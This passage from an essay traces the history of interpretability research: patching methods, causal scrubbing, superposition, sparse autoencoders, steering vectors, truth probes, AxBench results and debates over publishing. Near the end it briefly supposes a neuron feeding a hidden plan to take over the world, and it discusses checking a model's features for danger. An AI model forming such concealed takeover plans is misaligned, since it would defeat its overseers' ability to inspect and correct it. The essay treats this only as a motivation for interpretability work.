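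In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) found two kinds of failure that cause the approximation to overlook components that matter. A gradient only measures the slope at one point, so if the logit difference barely responds to small changes in an activation but jumps after a large one, the estimate will be close to zero even though the real patch has a large effect.

This formula revives the kind of method that Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to exclude. When it is applied to the pixels of an image, with the corrupted values set to zero and the gradient taken on the clean image, it becomes gradient times input, one of the saliency methods that had mixed results in the 2018 sanity checks. Within three years of coining the term, Olah was contributing to a project that used the same mathematics.

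Attribution patching does have an advantage over saliency maps, which usually have no correct answer to be compared with. It estimates the result of a specific experiment, so a researcher can check the estimates by running the actual patch on the highest-scoring components. But it is still open to an objection that Geiger and colleagues raised against gradient-based attribution in 2021, that a single score per location measures how much the location contributes but not what information it carries.

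### Who credited whom

The papers themselves contain more credit than the complaints on social media would suggest.

| Work | Earlier research on interventions that it credits |
|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues, 2021 | Giulianelli and colleagues, Elazar and colleagues, Vig and colleagues |
| Meng and colleagues, 2022 | Vig and colleagues |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Vig and colleagues, Geiger and colleagues, Meng and colleagues |
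| Causal scrubbing, Redwood Research, 2022 | Meng and colleagues, Wang and colleagues |

Academics were the first to swap activations between runs of a language model and measure the result. Vig and Geiger had each done this in 2020, so anyone who patched an activation in 2022 was repeating their operation. Nanda was therefore wrong to credit Meng and colleagues with introducing activation patching. When describing the method, Meng and colleagues write that Vig and colleagues had already shown mediation analysis to be a natural fit for this kind of problem. This acknowledgment is unsurprising, since Belinkov was an author of both papers.

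Nanda's later papers are more accurate. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) treats activation patching, causal tracing and interchange intervention as one technique and cites Vig and colleagues for it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) also lists several of the technique's other names. The safety-based community isn't solely to blame for the many names, since "causal mediation analysis", "interchange intervention" and "causal tracing" all came from papers by academics or their collaborators.

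The work on the name-copying circuit built openly on earlier causal methods, so "reinvention" is the wrong word for it. Wang and colleagues wrote that path patching generalises the approach of Vig and colleagues, and they also cited Geiger's work. Path patching had a partial precedent too in the paper by Meng and colleagues, who froze the feed-forward layers to see which routes carried an effect. Earlier work had found ten heads that account for a bias, but nobody in this line of research before Wang and colleagues had traced a language model's behaviour through 26 heads, given each type of head a role, and then reported a test that the explanation failed.

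In their introduction, Wang and colleagues also listed the papers by Meng and Geiger as examples of "work in mechanistic interpretability". So in 2022 at least some members of the safety-based community used the name for academics' work, even though others reserved it for their own.

The charge has more force against causal scrubbing. Redwood Research compared its method with causal tracing at some length but mentioned neither Vig nor Geiger, although Geiger's method was the closest precedent. Ignorance doesn't explain the omission, since someone who had worked on causal scrubbing admitted having known about the Stanford research, and Shlegeris had just co-written a paper that cited it. Readers of the post had to learn about the older method from the comments.

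The longer write-up, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, comes closest to overstating its novelty. In it, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues ask how well an interpretation explains the phenomenon under study, and write that, despite recent progress in mechanistic interpretability, "there hasn't been much work on this question". This is a fair description of 2022 if "mechanistic interpretability" covers only the safety-based community. But their colleagues at Redwood used the term to include Geiger's research, and in that sense of the term, Chan and colleagues left out a paper devoted to the question.

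Causal scrubbing still did more than repeat causal abstraction. It makes every permitted replacement at once and reduces the result to one number for the whole explanation. This is a harder test in one respect than swapping one location at a time, because errors in different parts of the hypothesis can add up, but it is weaker in that it never checks that the output changes when it should. Its different strengths make it worth having, and a comparison with causal abstraction would have made them easier to see.

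### A common account

Geiger et al. (2025) have since tried to describe all these methods together, restating mediation analysis, activation and path patching, causal tracing and causal scrubbing in terms of causal abstraction. They list "Mechanistic Interpretability" as a keyword.

In *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), Mueller and colleagues, who include academics and a researcher at Anthropic, start from mediation analysis. They complain that most interpretability studies use ad hoc evaluations and share no theoretical foundation, and that people often talk about mechanisms without defining the basic causal units. They propose classifying studies by which mediator they use and how they search for the mediators that matter, and they call for standard evaluations that would allow fair comparisons.

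In these terms, the earlier papers differ more in where they intervene on a network than in how. Vig and colleagues intervened on single neurons and attention heads, and searched by adding the most influential ones to a growing set. Meng and colleagues intervened on the activations at one token and one layer at a time, and tried every combination. Wang and colleagues intervened on attention heads and the paths between them, and searched backwards from the output. Experiments can then test whether a neuron, a head or a direction in activation space is the right unit, whichever community proposed it.

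The name for the survey's subject changed from "causal interpretability" in the original subtitle to "mechanistic interpretability" in the newer one.

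## Were superposition, sparse autoencoders and steering reinvented?

To run a causal experiment, a researcher has to choose what to change inside the model. Single neurons are an awkward choice because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In 2022 and 2023 the safety-based community adopted superposition as an explanation for this and sparse autoencoders as a remedy. It also began to control models with steering vectors, which are directions that a researcher adds to the activations. All three have academic precedents, the oldest of which long predate large language models.

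### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Suppose a model has two numbers in which to store three features. Three directions can't all be at right angles to each other in two dimensions, but the model can space them 120° apart and give each a length of 1. It stores several features at once by adding their directions, and reads one back by taking the dot product of the sum with that feature's direction.

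The dot product of two unit directions 120° apart is −0.5, so an active feature adds −0.5 to the reading of each of the other two. A ReLU, a common function in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Active features | Readings for A, B and C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

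When one feature is active, the model recovers the input perfectly. When two are active, each loses half its value to interference from the other, and when three are active, their directions cancel out.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, the squared error over all three features averages about 0.004. A model that stored A and B at right angles and always read C as zero would have an average error of 0.05, more than twelve times as large. But once each feature is active more than about 46% of the time, dropping one gives a smaller error.

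In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and then recover it through a ReLU. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features, at right angles, when features were usually active. When the features were rarer, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. When they were rarer still, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. The experiments show that networks can use superposition and when it helps, but they don't measure how much a large language model uses it.

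### Distributed coding, entanglement and word senses

The general idea that a group of neurons can represent more things than there are neurons in it is much older. Simon Thorpe discussed it in a 1989 paper on local and distributed coding. In a local code, each neuron stands for one thing, so eight neurons can represent eight things. In a dense distributed code, each thing has its own pattern across all the neurons, so eight on-off neurons can represent up to 256 things. Superposition also represents more things than there are neurons, and it lets the network represent several features together by adding their directions. Adding two patterns from a dense code may produce what looks like the pattern for something else.

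Entanglement is a looser match for superposition. In a 2012 review of representation learning, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that a good representation should "disentangle" the factors that explain the data, such as the lighting in a photograph and the position of the object. Much of the research that followed trained models to give each factor its own dimension. Entanglement and superposition both involve neurons that mix several things, but a network can mix two factors across two neurons without superposition, and rotating the axes is then enough to separate them. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, such as three features in two dimensions, so no rotation can separate them. Stephen Casper was therefore right that the two groups worked on closely related problems, but he went too far in equating superposition with entanglement.

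The closest precedent is a 2016 paper on word senses by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, which used the word "superposition". They studied word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words. "Tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something, and they argued that its embedding is roughly a weighted sum of separate vectors for these senses. To test this, they merged two unrelated words into one artificial word and trained new embeddings. The artificial word's vector was close to a weighted sum of the two original words' vectors. They then used sparse coding, the precursor of the sparse autoencoder, to recover the senses of real words.

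Elhage and colleagues added an explanation for why a network would use superposition. In their models, it depends on how rare and how important the features are, and the ReLU removes much of the interference. They also applied the idea to a network's layers, where later ones have to compute with the overlapping features.

"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) names the paper by Arora and colleagues as the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that the team knew of. It traces disentanglement to Bengio and colleagues and explains how the goals differ. It also covers distributed codes in neuroscience, Thorpe's subject, and compressed sensing, the field that a year later a pseudonymous critic urged Anthropic to build on. Casper thought that Olah's 2017 and 2020 papers had engaged poorly with the literature on entanglement, but he considered the 2022 discussion much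 more thorough. The charge of missing citations is fair for the early papers but mostly wrong for the 2022 one.

### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

If a model stores features in superposition, researchers need a way to recover them from its activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites a list of activations *x* as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. It works in two steps.

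1. An encoder computes how active each feature is: *f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ). The list *f* is usually much longer than *x*, but most of its entries are zero.
2. A decoder adds up the directions of the active features to reconstruct the activations: *x̂* = *W*_d*f* + *b*_d.

Training adjusts both steps to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a sparsity penalty. ‖*f*‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations, and the number λ sets how much the penalty matters. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use every feature on every input, and the features would have no reason to be meaningful. The penalty has a side effect, though. If a single feature should have the value 1 and λ is 0.2, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder reports 0.9. Several later designs try to prevent this shrinkage.

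Bruno Olshausen and David Field minimised almost the same quantity in 1996, while trying to explain the neurons in the first stage of the brain's visual processing, which respond to edges at particular places and angles. They represented small patches of natural photographs as sums of learned patterns, and penalised the reconstruction error plus a measure of how many patterns were in use. One of the three measures they considered was the absolute value, as in the formula above. The learned patterns looked much like the edges those neurons respond to. This technique became known as sparse coding, and the learned set of patterns as a dictionary.

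Sparse coding uses a search algorithm instead of an encoder to find the best combination of patterns for each image patch. This is slow but can be more accurate. In the two-dimensional example, a search can recover A and B when both are active, because adding their directions is the simplest way to produce the stored point. No one-step encoder of the kind above can return the right values for every feature on its own and every pair. An SAE loses some accuracy but is fast enough to process billions of activations.

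SPINE, a 2018 NLP method by Subramanian and colleagues, already used an autoencoder to turn word embeddings of 300 numbers into sparse vectors of 1,000. Its loss combined reconstruction error with two sparsity terms. To test whether the new dimensions were interpretable, the researchers showed people the top few words on one dimension, mixed with one that didn't belong. People picked out the intruder about 70% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for the original embeddings. But SPINE worked on embeddings, which are the same wherever a word appears, not on activations inside a language model.

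Three years later, in 2021, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun took that step with a transformer. Olshausen was one of the inventors of sparse coding. The team used it to learn a dictionary from the activations of BERT's layers, and presented the work at a workshop of NAACL, an ACL conference. Some directions separated the senses of an ambiguous word, and others, mostly in later layers, responded to patterns across a whole sentence or to repeated structures in a longer text. In the title, they described BERT's representations as "a linear superposition of transformer factors".

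The safety-based community reached the same approach in 2023. At Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). In their main example, they split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, which people found far easier to interpret than the neurons. The same autumn, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on small open Pythia models. They scored the features with automated explanations, compared them with older ways of choosing directions, and used them as the units for activation patching on the task of predicting the right name.

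The work was new mainly in its purpose, scale and tests. Both teams wanted units from which they could explain a model's computations, and they checked what happened when they changed those units. Barez and colleagues note in their survey that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. They also write that SAEs "are built directly on decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning".

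The two 2023 papers acknowledged this. Bricken and colleagues put "dictionary learning" in their subtitle and wrote that their approach built on a significant amount of earlier work. Cunningham and colleagues cited Olshausen and Field, and named the paper by Yun and colleagues as one of only a few that had learned such dictionaries from trained models. The newcomers were also familiar with the neuroscience. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, Bricken's doctoral thesis at Harvard (2025), described sparsity as a common thread connecting brains and artificial intelligence.

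Academics still felt that people had forgotten the older methods. *Methodological disaster zone*, a satirical rap on a Stanford website, includes the line "SPINE set the rules way back, but now it's cool" and rhymes SAEs with K-SVD and ICA, two older ways of splitting data into components. Its criticism is fair about the mathematics but leaves out the causal experiments.

The sanity checks that Adebayo and colleagues devised for saliency maps in 2018 also have a counterpart in SAE research. Researchers have trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and found that the usual summary scores often can't show whether an SAE has captured anything the model learned. Perhaps the text has a sparse structure that even a random network preserves. Researchers therefore need to compare a high score with the score from a random network, just as they compare a probe's accuracy with its accuracy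 on a control task.

### Steering vectors

Nishant Subramani, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters introduced the term "steering vectors" for language models in a 2022 ACL paper. They tested whether adding a vector to GPT-2's activations could make it produce a chosen sentence. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the vector by gradient descent until the sentence became likely. This worked almost perfectly for ordinary English sentences. They then subtracted the average vector for negative restaurant reviews from the average for positive ones. Adding the difference to a negative review's vector made the model write a more positive version of that review.

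In 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues, who came from the safety-based community, published a simpler method called activation addition. They ran GPT-2 XL on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then multiplied the difference by a number that set its strength and added it while the model processed a new prompt:

new activation = old activation + strength × (activation for "Love" − activation for "Hate").

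After the words "I hate you because", the altered model could continue with a declaration of affection.

Both methods add a vector to the activations of an unchanged model, and both use subtraction to isolate a quality such as sentiment. To find the vector, Subramani and colleagues needed many steps of gradient descent for every sentence, whereas Turner and colleagues needed two short runs of the model and no training. This meant a beginner could try steering in minutes. Turner and colleagues cited the earlier paper and said they were not the first to steer a language model by adding vectors. They justifiably claimed only to be the first to do so without optimisation.

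Later that year, Andy Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering, a term that covered both reading and steering. To find a direction for honesty, for example, a researcher collects activations while the model responds to paired prompts, one asking for an honest answer and the other for a dishonest one. The researcher then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the direction along which the differences within the pairs vary most. The researcher can project new activations onto this direction to read honesty, or add the direction to the activations to increase it.

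None of these operations was new, but Zou and colleagues applied them to an unusually wide range of subjects, including power-seeking, emotions and memorised text, and made a persuasive case for studying whole representations instead of single neurons. Belinkov's complaint that they had neglected five years of research is best understood as a criticism of the reading half of the method, where probes were an obvious alternative and researchers already knew a lot about how probes can mislead.

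### Contrast-consistent search and earlier probes

The same knowledge about probes bears on contrast-consistent search, the truth probe that Burns and colleagues trained without labels. They gave the model pairs of opposite statements, such as a question answered "yes" and the same question answered "no", and required the probe's answers to be consistent. If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities it gives to the two statements being true, the loss for the pair is

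(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01. Two answers of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9, which contradict each other, give 1.45.

The probe is linear, like many that NLP researchers had been training since about 2016. Its training signal was new, at least compared with the usual probes for grammar, because it came from logic rather than labels. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, the method was on average four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. It also kept working when a misleading prompt made the model answer wrongly. This matters for safety because people may one day need to know whether a statement is true when nobody can label it.

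The weakness is that other things besides truth also switch between a statement and its opposite. In late 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind added one of two irrelevant words, such as "banana" or "shed", to each question, and the unlabelled probes often learned to sort the questions by that word instead of by the answer. They also proved that a probe can achieve a low loss with almost any feature. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks had raised a similar doubt about labelled probes in 2019. The consistency loss removed labels as a source of error but did not resolve the older question of what a successful probe detects.

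Casper accused Burns and colleagues of neglecting the probing literature. That literature would have suggested the kind of test that later exposed the limits of their method, though it would not have given them the method itself.

### AxBench

By 2025 researchers had many ways to find a direction for a concept, but little agreement on which was best. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared them on the same tasks. The team, mostly at Stanford, included Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts, who had developed interchange interventions, and Christopher Manning, who had co-written the syntactic probe paper. So NLP researchers were testing sparse autoencoders, the safety-based community's favourite tool.

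They used the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open Google model, and 500 concepts taken from the labels of existing SAE features. For *detection*, a method had to tell texts that contained the concept from those that did not. The score is the chance that the method ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For *steering*, the method had to bring the concept into the model's answer to an unrelated instruction. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero gives zero.

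The table shows average scores over two layers of each model.

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a model in words | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction for both tasks | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | Trains a classifier on labelled examples | 0.94 | 0.10 |
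| Representation engineering | Uses principal component analysis, as Zou and colleagues did | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| SAE | Uses the feature whose label matches the concept | 0.70 | 0.16 |

SAEs were not competitive at detecting concepts or at steering. The difference in means, which takes a few lines of code, was far better at detection and also better at steering. The reading method from representation engineering did about as badly as the SAEs. Probes were excellent at detection but poor at steering, which fits the old warning that a direction can contain information without the model using that direction. Prompting beat every method that changed activations, including ReFT-r1, one of the best of them, which *AxBench* introduced.

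The comparison is a little unfair to SAEs, because they learn their features without labels while most of their competitors had labelled examples of each concept. When Wu and colleagues used those examples to pick the best feature, the SAE's detection score rose to about 0.92, but its steering did not improve. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov found that a feature that is active when a concept appears in the input is often not the one that puts the concept into the output. When they selected features by their effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with supervised methods, so the SAEs' steering results on the benchmark were partly due to bad labels.

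Some of the strongest evidence against SAEs came from the safety-based community. In March 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that simple linear probes were better than SAE-based ones at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and decided to give SAEs a lower priority. An SAE may still be the better tool when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for. But for a known concept, methods that NLP researchers would have recognised in 2018 were hard to beat, so omitting them as baselines was a more serious problem than not crediting earlier work.

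### Cammarata's case against superposition

SAEs make most sense if a network's own neurons are hopelessly mixed. Nick Cammarata, who wrote *Zoom In* with Olah, had helped to establish that view, but he withdrew it on 15 October 2026. By then he worked at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that researchers, including himself, had misread the original evidence for superposition.

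The best-known example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, which the two have in common. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

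The other example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. In *Zoom In*, Cammarata and Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata writes that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and that this was the only such circuit he ever saw. He blames InceptionV1's many other confusing neurons on its architecture. After improvements that changed neither the model's size nor its training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general, and did not combine unrelated things.

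He proposes "recursive generalization" in place of superposition, meaning that a neuron comes to respond to additional, related patterns during training. In one of his examples, a neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later to "diy" as well, and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", in which "i" and "y" are never adjacent. Someone who saw only the responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

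For language models, the evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on what counts as a single thing and how many weak activations one includes.

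Much of the apparent change since 2023 comes from the definitions. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that the earlier figure came from short explanations GPT-4 had written for about 307,000 neurons, of which only 5,203 accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. A neuron can easily have one main meaning and still fail that test. In a review of the reactions, thezvi also objected that the jump from 1.7% to 90% compared two different measures.

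IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. This is a serious objection, because with enough imagination one can find something in common between almost any two things. It applies most to descriptions that someone devised only after seeing all the examples. It applies less to "V shape", which predicts that new V-shaped images should activate the neuron and round ones should not.

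Nanda's other worry, as Hindustan Times describes it, was that people may understand part of what a neuron does and still find it hard to be sure they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might also contribute to a plan to take over the world whenever it is active together with a neuron for socks. "Enumerative safety", the hope that researchers could check every feature in a model for danger, faced the same difficulty, and readable neurons don't remove it.

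Clean neurons also don't rule out superposition. The Alignment Forum post treats polysemanticity as an observation about neurons, and superposition as one explanation for it. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must respond to more than one feature. But a transformer also stores information in its residual stream. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, which all add their results to a residual stream of only 1,600 numbers. If most of those neurons have distinct meanings, the stream has to carry more features than it has dimensions. Clean neurons would then be evidence for superposition in the stream, though they would weaken the case for it among the neurons.

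The technical companion to the essay, which appeared on 10 November, makes a more modest claim. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model that each word passes through, the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, another model could tell texts that activated a neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. This partly answers Nanda, since a vague description should make poor predictions, although random text is an easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

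Two further studies had appeared by the end of November. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, reports a similar sparsity test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. An explanation of a single prediction therefore has more parts in a larger model, though the test provides little evidence about whether each neuron has a clear meaning.

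The other study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examined what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. It found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. For example, one neuron in a Llama model responds both to questions about a password cracker called John the Ripper and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have almost nothing in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely.

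All this work is very recent, and Cammarata still calls his argument a working hypothesis. The work also returns to research that some academics never stopped doing. Tigges and colleagues cite both Arora and colleagues and Elhage and colleagues for superposition, and they list researchers who kept studying neurons while others turned to SAEs. One of these is Mor Geva, whose 2021 paper at EMNLP, another ACL conference, described neurons as memories that detect a pattern in the text and promote certain words. The neuron that writes "John" closely fits that description.

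Neurons also have a practical advantage over SAEs because they need no separate training. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

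## From forum posts to shared workshops

Some recent studies of neurons appeared as essays or forum posts. The safety-based community had long relied on forums, company web pages such as Anthropic's, and invitation-only meetings such as a 2023 workshop at MIT, while NLP researchers published in conference proceedings. A researcher from each group could therefore study the same model without reading the other's work, although most of it was free online.

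This began to change in 2023. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's slides, the first conference papers by people who called their own work mechanistic interpretability appeared at ICLR that year. By then, members of the community were also arguing about whether to publish such work at all.

### The debate over publishing

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, and Lawrence Chan, who led the longer write-up of causal scrubbing, set out the arguments in a 2023 forum post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* They asked whether findings about how networks work internally might advance capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, faster than alignment, and saw three ways this could happen.

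1. An attempt to make a network easier to interpret might also make it more capable. They knew of no case.
2. A finding might inspire someone to design a better network. Two recent papers had cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation, and the researchers behind those papers had confirmed this.
3. Interpretability tools might speed up development. A company that could see whether a model had learned a concept could adjust its training more quickly.

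A paper on H3, a language model design from late 2022, had set off the discussion. H3 replaces most attention layers with a component that needs less compute, and its designers had used the induction head task to find out what that component lacked. In a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, someone who had discussed the question with Hobbhahn recalls that people in AI safety saw H3 as a capabilities advance that had come from interpretability. The commenter didn't think it should change anyone's mind much.

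Hobbhahn and Chan also gave a long list of reasons to publish. They argued that alignment is probably hard enough to need many people, who have to see each other's work to build on it. Newcomers can't read documents that circulate among friends, and they need publications to get noticed. People who know they will publish check their results more carefully and get outside criticism. Hobbhahn and Chan also thought interpretability suited academic venues unusually well because it was less speculative than other safety research and overlapped with established fields.

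They worried most that the benefits and the danger would grow together. Interpretability had contributed very little to capabilities, but perhaps only because it was not yet good enough to contribute much to anything. They recommended deciding project by project and ranked the options by effort and readership size.

| Where the work goes | Who reads it |
|---|---|
| A private document | A small circle of trusted people, usually without newcomers |
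| LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | Probably the public readership with the largest share of people who care about alignment |
| A preprint server | Academics, who usually don't count blog posts as research |
| A major conference | The widest and most mixed readership |

The ranking was not strict, since a popular social media thread could bring a forum post to academics' attention, as happened with Nanda's work on grokking. Hobbhahn and Chan considered basic insights into how networks function the riskiest kind of research, probing less risky, and finding yet another circuit hardly risky at all. By that standard, most work that overlapped with NLP interpretability could have gone straight to a conference.

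They also collected opinions, which differed widely. Nanda wanted a large field that included academics, even those excited about capabilities, and he thought "do no harm" was an unrealistic standard. He cared more about which projects people chose, because he thought research that would do direct harm if published was probably not worth doing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, would have preferred a thriving community that shared its research internally but not with outsiders. A contributor identified only as Lucius thought that proper alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training. He thought such knowledge would very likely make models much more capable, so he wanted confidentiality agreements in place before anyone had it.

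In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, one person who had students at the University of Melbourne wanted to recruit professors and their students "aggressively", because these academics would publish something anyway and the commenter preferred that it be on interpretability rather than capabilities. The commenter added that successful recruitment would weaken LessWrong's influence over norms such as when to publish.

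James Payor took the opposite view. He thought interpretability researchers were seeking prestige from capabilities researchers, who would give the most prestige to whatever helped them most. He called the Transformer Circuits papers great work but expected that publishing them had been harmful. He preferred to keep results within a research group and recruit through invitation-only workshops. Nanda was surprised, since his impression was that interpretability researchers published too little for wider audiences, though perhaps too many blog posts. Another commenter quoted an argument that interpretability would improve as software does, through thousands of small contributions from its users, which secrecy would prevent.

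Secrecy was an especially weak reason to avoid conferences, because someone looking for ideas to improve a model can read a public forum as easily as a conference paper. H3's designers had taken theirs from a company web page. If a result was safe enough to post on LessWrong, presenting it at an NLP workshop added little risk. Fear of advancing capabilities explains some private documents and closed meetings, but not why the community put so little of its extensive public work where NLP researchers would look.

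Many academics also wanted interpretability to lead to better models, which was what worried Soares and Payor. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, argues that researchers should look for methods that turn analysis into better models. It cites the study of attention as a precedent, since people who investigated odd patterns in attention went on to make fundamental improvements.

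### Speed and review

Most of the practical arguments against conferences were about time. In Transformer's article on insularity, Hobbhahn says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Krueger, the machine learning professor quoted in the same article, had asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual venues. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to do it.

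Only the last of these answers is about time. The researchers who gave the first assumed that nobody outside the circle had anything useful to add, and they were poorly placed to check this.

Web pages also did some things better than papers. Readers of an interactive article can browse a model's features one by one instead of seeing only the few examples that fit on a page. Forum comments can appear within hours and are sometimes as good as a referee's report, as were some of the replies to the causal scrubbing post.

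*Transformer* describes peer review in computer science as hard, unpaid and obligatory, and reports that overworked academics increasingly hand it to ChatGPT, a practice ICML has condemned. Researchers across machine learning now post preprints, so the important papers at a conference are often already well known when it opens.

Academics had also stopped waiting for review before sharing their work, but most of their preprints later entered a permanent record. The ACL keeps its papers in a free archive, where a search for "probing" returns work from 2018 alongside work from last year. A forum post mainly reaches people who know the forum, can be edited after others have cited it, and usually doesn't count towards an academic career. Comments are also a less dependable form of review, because someone with the right expertise has to happen to read the post.

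Academics could not easily join the discussion either. To become a member of the Alignment Forum, a researcher needs the trust of existing members and can earn it by posting good work on LessWrong. According to the moderators, working on alignment professionally is not enough. LessWrong was open to everyone, but Krueger wrote there that some of the confident claims on the site had led established researchers to dismiss its users.

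### The ACL's rule on preprints

NLP conferences also made things harder for people who liked to post early. ACL reviewers do not know whose papers they are judging, and from 2018 the society protected this anonymity by restricting preprints. Its *Submission, Review and Citation Policy* barred authors from posting or updating a version under their own names from one month before the submission deadline until they received a decision. Conferences would reject papers that broke this rule. The ACL recommended the same rule for workshops at its conferences that used anonymous review.

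Suppose a conference had a deadline of 15 June and announced its decisions on 15 August. A team that posted its preprint on 10 May could submit the paper but could not post a corrected version until August. If it had waited until 20 May to post the preprint, it could not have submitted the paper at all. According to ACL Rolling Review, which manages submissions to the society's conferences, the rule also covered advertising a preprint.

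A research group that planned its year around conferences could work within this rule. It was much more awkward for people who treated the forum post as the real publication and wrote the paper afterwards, because they would have had to keep quiet for about three months. They could easily submit instead to machine learning conferences, which let authors post at any time. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the rule discouraged the safety-based community from submitting, and Michael Saxon complained in 2023 that it held back junior NLP researchers too.

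ACL dropped its anonymity period at the start of 2024. It adopted a working group's recommendations on 12 January and announced that the period would not apply to papers for the 15 February deadline. Authors still have to remove their names from the submission, but they can post and discuss the work elsewhere at any time. ACL asks them not to overpublicise it, so that there are still enough qualified reviewers who don't know who wrote it.

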